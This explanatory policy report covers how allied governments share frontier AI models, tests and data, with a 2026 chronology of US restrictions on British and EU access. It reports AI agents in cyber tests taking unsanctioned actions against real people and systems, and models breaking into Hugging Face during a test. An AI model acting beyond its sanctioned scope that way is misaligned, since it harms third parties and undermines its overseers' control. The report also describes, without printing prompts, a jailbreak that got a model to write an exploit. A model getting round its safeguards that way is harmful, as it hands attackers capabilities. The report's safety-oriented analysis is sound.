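# How democratic allies share AI models, evaluations and data securely

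## What allies share and what protects it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to build one, but many governments want to know what these models can do, use them in public services and defence, and learn quickly of any problems with them. Allied democracies therefore exchange models, access to models, test methods, test results and data with each other and with the companies. The practice is new, and Britain founded its testing institute only in November 2023.

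Governments own very little of what they share. In December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against forcing developers to submit models for testing, partly because, he said, frontier development happens mostly in the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Among democracies, that means mostly American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from DSIT, then Britain's technology department, names the company as Google LLC of Mountain View, California. A government that offers an ally access to a frontier model is usually offering a model that a company owns, on terms that the company set and the White House can influence.

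### What changes hands

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working copy. Whoever holds them can run the model without the owner's help or knowledge, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the owner cannot take them back. In February 2023 Meta sent its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

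*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that case and rates the risk of each kind of access. It gives permission to read a model's internals a high risk of theft, and permission to change them the highest risk overall, because the recipient could plant a hidden trigger or remove safety controls. The ratings are indicative and draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They concern private testers rather than government ones, and Google supported the work.

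Outside testers more often get remote access, which lets them send prompts and receive replies over a network without ever holding the weights. They can measure the model's abilities this way, but they can also use those abilities, including the harmful ones. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft through remote access as medium, because a patient user can collect enough replies to train a copycat model, a technique called distillation. They rate the risk of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as high.

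Testers' access to a model also varies in depth. With black-box access, they see only the model's replies. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, or lets testers fine-tune the model by training it a little more on their own examples. White-box access opens the weights and architecture. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders rarely get more than black-box access and that developers decide who does. They list the pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes among the examples of deeper access.

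The tester owns the test questions and methods. Sharing them lets an ally rerun a test and check the result, but a developer who receives them can train a model to pass, on purpose or by accident, and the test then measures very little. Some questions are also dangerous to share because they draw on knowledge of how to misuse a model. Testers therefore share their software more freely than their questions. The British institute gives away its software, Inspect, and several other national institutes use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Even close partners have not settled how much more to share. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this among the questions that an international meeting of institutes left open in December 2025.

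Governments can use test results to decide which dangers to prepare for, and developers can use them to find which safeguards need fixing. Attackers could use the same results to learn what works, which is why Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as the chief risk. Developers also worry that rivals will see bad results early. Britain publishes a summary and withholds the detail. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a public overview of two years of testing, but the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

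Incident and threat reports lose their value fast. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, during a cyber test. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) recounts that the British institute and Meta had their own incidents to report within weeks. Recipients of such reports can fix the same vulnerability in their own systems, but the owner of a report risks embarrassment, legal claims and, if the vulnerability remains, copycat attacks. Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for reporting such incidents publicly, so much of the disclosure depends on who chooses to tell whom.

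Training data is the material a model learns from, and operational data is what public bodies and armed forces produce as they work, such as hospital records or sensor recordings. The recipient can use either to build or improve a model. Developers fear that someone who knows the data and training methods could build a similar model without access to the weights. Governments are often concerned about privacy or military secrecy, and a leak of personal data harms people who had no say in the exchange. Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to share proprietary data with the British institute for joint research. Five months later, The Star reported that the institute's researchers still do not learn how developers train the top models.

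### The bodies involved

AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, housed at the standards agency NIST. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the old abbreviation is still more familiar. CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. It is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which puts AISI's closest partner in opposition to Britain whenever Britain considers regulating AI.

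The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike AISI, it has legal powers to demand information and access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises member states on threats and drafts security certification schemes.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings together government bodies that work on testing methods. CAISI founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

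Allies also cooperate through three older or broader groupings. The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing arrangement of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. AUKUS is a defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States that covers submarines and advanced military technology, including AI. The G7, a forum of seven large democracies, agrees on common principles but does not run tests. Membership of these groups and the Network overlaps only partly. France belongs to the Network but not the Five Eyes, while New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but not the Network, so clearance to share in one group does not carry over to another.

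By May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had voluntarily agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

### Three layers of protection

Legal permission determines whether an exchange may happen. It includes export licences, privacy law, contracts and memoranda of understanding. Memoranda record what the parties intend and are often not legally binding. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026 to share information on AI risks and testing practice (Australian Government, 2026).

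Under institutional rules, the receiving organisation vets its staff, has them sign confidentiality terms, logs who opened what, and limits what they may pass on. Intelligence and military bodies also add classification markings that state which countries may receive a document.

Data needs technical protection in transit, in storage and in use. Encryption covers the first two by scrambling the data so that someone who taps the line or steals a disk cannot read it without the key. Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary processor must unscramble data to compute with it, and at that moment whoever runs the machine could read it. Some chips offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that stays hidden from the machine's operator. These chips can also send a distant party signed proof of which software is running inside it.

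No layer of protection can replace another, because a contract will not stop a thief with a stolen password, and encryption will not stop an authorised recipient from forwarding a report. The developer also has more control than the tester. In the list of safeguards that Hurel and colleagues propose, the developer is responsible for every technical measure, while the two share responsibility for all the contractual ones, whose terms the tester can negotiate.

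### A British request for an unreleased American model

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. Even so, eWEEK reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI already had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

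Policymakers in London disagree about whether that is enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British arrangements. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government tabled a bill clause in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Yet in December Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests, fearing that Britain would lose access to foreign technology. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements. A statute could penalise a company for launching an untested model in Britain, but it is hard to see how it could make a Californian company share an unreleased model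 if the American government had asked the company to wait.

Suppose, then, that a tester at AISI asks an American developer for a model due out in a month. The request needs several permissions.

1. The developer has to agree. In its memorandum with DSIT, Google DeepMind offers AISI priority technical access for 36 months, but the document is voluntary and not legally binding. A developer can simply decline. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month.

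2. The White House must not object. A June 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary preview by the US government ahead of any other trusted partner, meaning any other organisation or government with early access, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains. In September a White House request interrupted AISI's access for 17 days. The stated aim was to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

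3. Export law may require a licence. That turns on whether use of a model from abroad counts as an export. The request fails if the Commerce Department refuses a licence, and it can stall if the developer's lawyers would rather not guess.

4. Personal data needs its own agreement. The memorandum with Google DeepMind forbids the parties to process any between them without one. A test that uses human volunteers, or prompts from recorded conversations, may involve such data. If nobody has signed the agreement, that part of the test drops out and the rest can go ahead.

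Next come the rules about people and records.

5. AISI limits who knows. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, describes named lists of staff for each group, access only for those who need it, and two code names, one for the company and one for the exercise. A leak at this stage could cost AISI the next model as well as this one.

6. The two sides must settle what the developer may record. Here good security advice collides with good testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log sessions and review query patterns, which helps to catch distillation. AISI wants guarantees that developers do not log its prompts, so that its tests stay secret. Both have a point, and unless some technical method lets each side check the other, one of them has to take a promise on trust.

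The technical arrangements can defeat the request even after everyone has said yes.

7. AISI needs the right version of the model. It asks for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, as well as the version meant for the public, and for the ability to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune. If the developer supplies only the public version, AISI may mistake a well-guarded model for a weak one.

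8. The connection and the accounts must hold. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, an access point built for the agreed task alone, and credentials that expire automatically. Otherwise a thief with a tester's password gets an unreleased model, or a forgotten account stays open after the test ends.

9. AISI must be able to contain what it tests. In July 2026 agents in its cyber tests took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, by eWEEK's account, some of them against real people and systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. A request that arrived during the pause could have failed for reasons that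 had nothing to do with the developer.

10. There must be enough time. In 2024 AISI allowed one to two weeks for a light automated round, including checks and reporting, about the same for standard tests with some manual work, and several weeks for the deepest. A delay of 17 days would use up more than half of the month in this example. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but how similar is similar enough remains an open scientific question.

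If all ten hold, AISI tests the model and reports to the developer before launch. The developer may fix what AISI found or launch anyway, since AISI cannot forbid a release. If Australia's new institute asks to see the findings, the memorandum between the two governments supports discussing them, but the developer still owns its confidential material.

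## How allied access to American models was cut and restored in 2026

American officials interrupted allies' access to frontier models twice in 2026, through an export order in June and a request to developers in September. Allies also sometimes had to wait when no order was in force, because a company had chosen other recipients or was still consulting the White House.

### Britain tests Mythos while the EU waits

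In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for public release. The company set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, 12 American technology companies formed the core group, and Anthropic did not name the other 40 organisations it gave access.

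AISI published its own assessment of the model a week after the announcement. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test anything.

The Decoder attributed the gap mainly to expertise. AISI had already tested at least 16 models and could pay above standard government rates. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire, and some of its leadership posts were empty in autumn 2025. The American government may also have played a part. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported on 12 May that Washington had so far opposed any wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Schaefer names no source for this, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was Anthropic's own.

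The European Commission continued to ask Anthropic for access. On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that talks with the company had not secured it. Anthropic had declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. Five days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had met the company four or five times.

OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission a cyber model of its own, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, in a letter that week from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads its work with governments. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes the two sides as still in talks. Schaefer reports that sharing was already under way, with the AI Office, governments and businesses all due to receive the model and briefings from OpenAI's engineers. On either account, the EU's prospects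 of access differed sharply between two American companies under the same government.

Anthropic then changed its position. Over the last weekend of May, it told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA then waited more than three months for the model.

### The executive order of 2 June

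On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order on how the government would examine such models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process with developers. The order is the only decision in this chronology whose full text the American government published.

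A classified benchmark first measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. All of this is voluntary. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale reads the order as giving the government no veto and leaving developers in control of when they release.

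The order is less favorable to allies than that reading suggests, because the 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. Even an ally on the list could therefore receive a model a month after the American government. An ally not on the list would have to wait for the public release, which may never come for a model like Mythos. The order does not mention foreign governments, and its stated purpose for giving partners early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

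One clause rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing, but another preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department already had the power to control exports, and it used that power ten days later.

### The cutoff of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

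At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's statement is the main evidence for what the directive required. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an unnamed American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Whether Commerce may treat the use of a model over a network as an export is a separate legal question.

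The government's reasons are harder to establish. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published at the end of the month, traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while it was trying to restore access to Fable 5, and the government may care less about one exploit than about what else the same method could unlock.

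Some early users kept their access to Mythos, including two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, which confirmed that they still had the April preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, citing Bloomberg). The older preview probably survived because the directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But according to Outlook Business, ENISA had an invitation and could not get in after the order, which the directive's scope does not explain.

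Britain fared no better at first. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", but it gives no source for the exchange. The article lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that lost access to Mythos, yet it also says ENISA's access was still under discussion days before the order. Bloomberg reported that ENISA never had access, which fits better with what the Commission said in September.

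### Evian and the American list

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the cutoff weekend began, and several delegations raised the cutoff with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban on foreign nationals. This account comes from three unnamed diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). One of them said that the partners could be countries or companies. Access for countries might include a body like AISI, but access for companies could give a European bank the model while its own government still had no way to examine it.

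Another diplomat expected no statement on the subject the next day, when technology was on the agenda. The leaders did take the idea to the companies, according to *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump at the summit, and Trump later said that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. But on 25 June The Next Web described separate talks between Brussels and the White House that had still not restored access.

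Americans regained access first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The evidence is stronger here than for Evian because journalists saw the letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes it at length, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw it too.

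The letter removed the licence requirement for more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. A British engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a British official in London could not. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

An ally's good standing may have made little difference anyway. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The partner in question was reportedly a telecoms company in South Korea, which is an American treaty ally and a member of the Network.

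OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. On the day of Lutnick's letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved and promised wider access within weeks. It did so because the administration had asked it to, and that request alone kept the model from most allied users for a time.

### How the models came back

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the export controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change on X. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

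To restore access, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

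Anthropic also expanded its commitments to the American government. It promised designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, computing power for tests, and help from its technical staff. AISI had worked on Fable 5 alongside American testers before the launch, but Anthropic made these new commitments only to the American government.

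Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The controls on it had ended, but as of 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to the American organisations on the list and was still coordinating with the government about "domestic and international partners". An informal understanding had replaced the export order, and under it Anthropic consulted officials before giving foreign organisations access.

AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 in July, when agents in its cyber tests took the unsanctioned actions described earlier. Anthropic's two statements give no date or terms for that access. The lifting of the controls on 30 June removed the need for a licence, and AISI most likely then received the model under its existing voluntary arrangement with the company. It may instead have been among the first international partners that Washington accepted. The AI minister assured Parliament that month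 that AISI already had pre-release access to Anthropic's recent core models, which is consistent with either explanation.

### A framework that allies could not read

The June order set a deadline of about 1 August for the voluntary framework, and the administration finished it around then. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the White House would not publish it. Staff went through the framework with invited companies, and other companies did not learn what it contained.

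The order required secrecy only for the classified benchmark. Keeping the rest secret was a choice, and it left allies unable to find out whether they could ever count as trusted partners. When Axios asked the EU and Britain, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply, so one or both may have known more than they disclosed. Two months after Evian, nobody had said publicly whether a foreign government could qualify.

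The EU gained some leverage on 2 August, when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. The Commission had said in May that it would use those powers to get access to Mythos if it had to.

### September: one door opens and another closes

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. The first detailed account came from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that they described concern in Whitehall. The basic fact does not depend on these sources, because Anthropic's own announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete,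 later acknowledged the lack of access.

OpenAI did not withhold its model in the same way. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release on 3 September. ENISA had the model within about a week of that release.

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed on the record that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency still had no access to the newer 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had specified which configuration ENISA received, and a version with more safeguards can produce quite different test results.

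The dates don't support blaming ENISA's wait on the June export order. About 102 days passed between Anthropic's promise at the end of May and the Commission's confirmation. The export controls were in force for 18 of those days, and 72 came after the government lifted them. AISI was using Mythos 5 for part of that time. Something else delayed ENISA, whether Anthropic's negotiations with the Commission, its consultations with Washington, or both. The Commission has not said whether its new powers or pressure from the European Parliament helped to end the wait.

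### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The wording of the request, its date and any time limit are not known.

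The administration official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to accept as it stands, because AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June and GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September. The official could still be right if American testers had gone first each time. The policy would then have set the order of testing, and it would have hurt AISI only when the American review left too little time before the launch.

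It is also unclear whether the request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The company did so more than three weeks before the story broke, and it declined to comment to Politico. But its announcement said it was coordinating with the government to widen access "as quickly as possible", which suggests that officials were already involved.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again give AISI early access. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for any of the year's other main decisions. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The reversal would fit a broader shift, since Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must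 report security incidents. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was by then preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

Permission to share does not oblige a developer to share, and AISI went back to relying on the companies' goodwill.

### The decisions and the delays

The delays below end at the first public confirmation of access, so the actual delays could be a few days shorter. For the September request, only the dates of the press reports are available.

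| Date in 2026 | Decision | Allies affected | Length of delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to chosen organisations | EU bodies; AISI has access | About five months until ENISA gets a Mythos model | Company announcement; Commission on the record |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All | Fable 5: 19 days. Mythos 5: seven weeks at most for AISI, 90 days for ENISA | Anthropic's statements; unnamed US official |
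| 26 June | Commerce clears more than 100 American organisations for Mythos 5 | All remain excluded | 14 days for the Americans, longer for allies | Letter that journalists saw and quoted |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | All | Fable 5 returns the next day; Mythos 5 returns in stages | Anthropic's statement; Lutnick's public post |
| August | White House keeps its testing framework private | All | None directly | Three unnamed sources |
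| 1 September | Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1 | Britain and the EU | 40 days until the reported reversal; later access unconfirmed | Company announcement; AISI's director |
| 24 September (report) | White House asks developers to hold new models back from AISI | Britain | 17 days between reports | Unnamed American and British officials |
| 11 October (report) | White House drops the request | Britain | Ends the delay, if developers choose to share | Telegraph report without official confirmation |

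## Four views on how far allies should share

The cutoffs of 2026 made governments, companies and analysts say how far sharing should go, and most of their answers fit one of four positions. American officials want the owner's government to examine a new model and secure its own systems before anyone abroad gets the model. Several G7 leaders want a group of allies to have early access on agreed terms. Others argue that allies need their own models and computing because they can't base their security on access that a foreign government can withdraw overnight. Some researchers would rather build systems in which sharing requires little trust.

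Many people hold more than one of these positions. On the same day, French President Emmanuel Macron asked Washington for access and promised more money for French AI. The purpose of the access also matters. A government may want to test a model, defend its networks with it or run public services on it, and an arrangement that works for one purpose can fail for another.

### National review first

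A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time because they have to write a fix and install it everywhere, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. A government that sees a new model early therefore has good reason to repair its own systems before the model spreads. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, puts the cyber defence of national security systems, the Department of War and civilian federal agencies first. Stan reports that an administration official gave the same reason for the September request.

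American officials also worry about where a model goes after an ally receives it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in a letter of 12 June of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which draws on a copy seen by Reuters. This warning doesn't show that anyone had diverted a model. But an ally acting in good faith could still let a model be diverted, for example through a careless contractor.

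Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, defended the June decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it by raising concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny that contact, but said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He also argued for keeping the power in reserve, because companies now know that Commerce has tools to limit a model's spread if they ignore the voluntary route in the June order. By that reasoning, the possibility of compulsory limits is what makes voluntary review work.

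President Trump has a less defensive reason, based on advantage, that would apply even to an ally with perfect security. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he told Axios. Its article *Trump puts allies on notice* describes a White House that now judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race.

The best objection is that the policy covers far more than its security reasons justify. Lutnick's letter named rivals' intelligence services, yet the order shut out every foreign national, including the defenders of allied networks that run much the same software as American ones. More than 170 technology executives argued in an open letter that the curbs deprived defenders of their strongest tools while China's abilities advanced, according to DW. If a hospital system in Manchester and a federal agency in Virginia use the same vulnerable program,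 giving only the agency a head start on fixing it leaves the hospitals exposed. An attacker could then also reach the agency through a British supplier.

The review also has a large gap. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that it applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including a Chinese one, without asking the US government. Keeping a model from allied testers also doesn't prevent its theft from the developer. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said in October that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher.

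A defender of the policy could answer that even a temporary, imperfect head start is useful. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, a 30-day review fits well within that lead, and American agencies can use it. The letter to Anthropic did not go through the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler responded to complaints about the process by saying it did not have to. Speed has some value when a dangerous model is already on sale. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that major policy now comes in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

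The window argument justifies only a short review with a fixed end, after which allies get the model. It doesn't justify the June order, which had no stated end, and it justifies the September request only if that request had an undisclosed time limit. The argument is also hard to reconcile with another of the administration's programmes. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a scheme, created by executive order in July 2025, to sell allies complete packages of American infrastructure, tools and models, with faster export licence reviews for the companies chosen. Buyers now have to consider what would happen to their package if Commerce sent another letter.

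### An allied circle

At the Evian summit, Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the danger of frontier models, but he criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate*. He argued that democracies share an interest in keeping advanced AI from authoritarian governments, so their government agencies should cooperate directly on security before anything else.

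Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, explained why an ally's weakness is also an American problem: "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected." Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* also reports Macron's commercial argument that nobody will buy American AI if they fear that someone could shut it off at any moment. The argument doesn't depend on goodwill from Washington, which may be why Macron used it on a president who judges alliances by what the United States gains from them.

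Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their testing institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis that AI causes or worsens, such as a global financial crash. The paper says excluding them weakens the evidence and habits of cooperation that everyone would need in such a crisis. The claim is plausible, but it depends on whether foreign testers find things that American testers miss.

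The meaning of "agreed terms" is less settled. Louise Marie Hurel, who led the RUSI study on secure access, sets out the most detailed proposal in a commentary for RUSI. Hurel accepts that some people should get more access than others, but objects that nobody outside can see who sets the tiers, by what criteria, or what a country can do if it is placed in a lower one. In Hurel's account, "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one, because it doesn't specify what the partner may do with the model. Hurel wants governments to publish what triggers a review and what a partner must do to qualify. They should also adopt principles that security engineers have used for decades, giving each user the least access the task needs, for a limited time. Hurel also asks whether the 30 days in the June order is the minimum that a cyber review needs or simply the number that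 negotiators could agree on. Chatham House's report that lobbying had brought the period down from 90 days suggests the second.

Company leaders also want a circle of allies, but they disagree about who should lead it. At a closed lunch at Evian, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for an American-led coalition that would shape international rules, and Canada backed the idea. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, attributes the account of the lunch to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. OpenAI's Sam Altman instead asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks. An American-led coalition could keep the present arrangement, in which Washington gets access first and its partners later, while a forum with its own experts would have some standing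 to question it.

The summit produced little of either. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. These studies are useful but don't give anyone access to a model.

Hurel acknowledges the objection that standards bodies move more slowly than governments in a hurry, and suggests working in stages, with a shared vocabulary and minimum disclosure rules now and formal standards later. That seems sensible, and ENISA would at least have known what it was waiting for.

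A harder objection is that no agreement binds a government that can still cut off access. Axios points out that the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access after it lifted the June controls. Companies can reduce this risk a little. Hurel recalls that Microsoft promised in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, though it could lose. Washington may also ask in return for concessions that allies refuse to make. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", just as officials were arranging a technology dialogue with the Americans.

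Allies have things to trade. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. The White House was still restricting their access to frontier models when they joined, so joining gained them little at the time. Supporters of an allied circle have to rely mainly on Macron's bet that American companies will lose customers and that the US government will care.

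### Self-reliance

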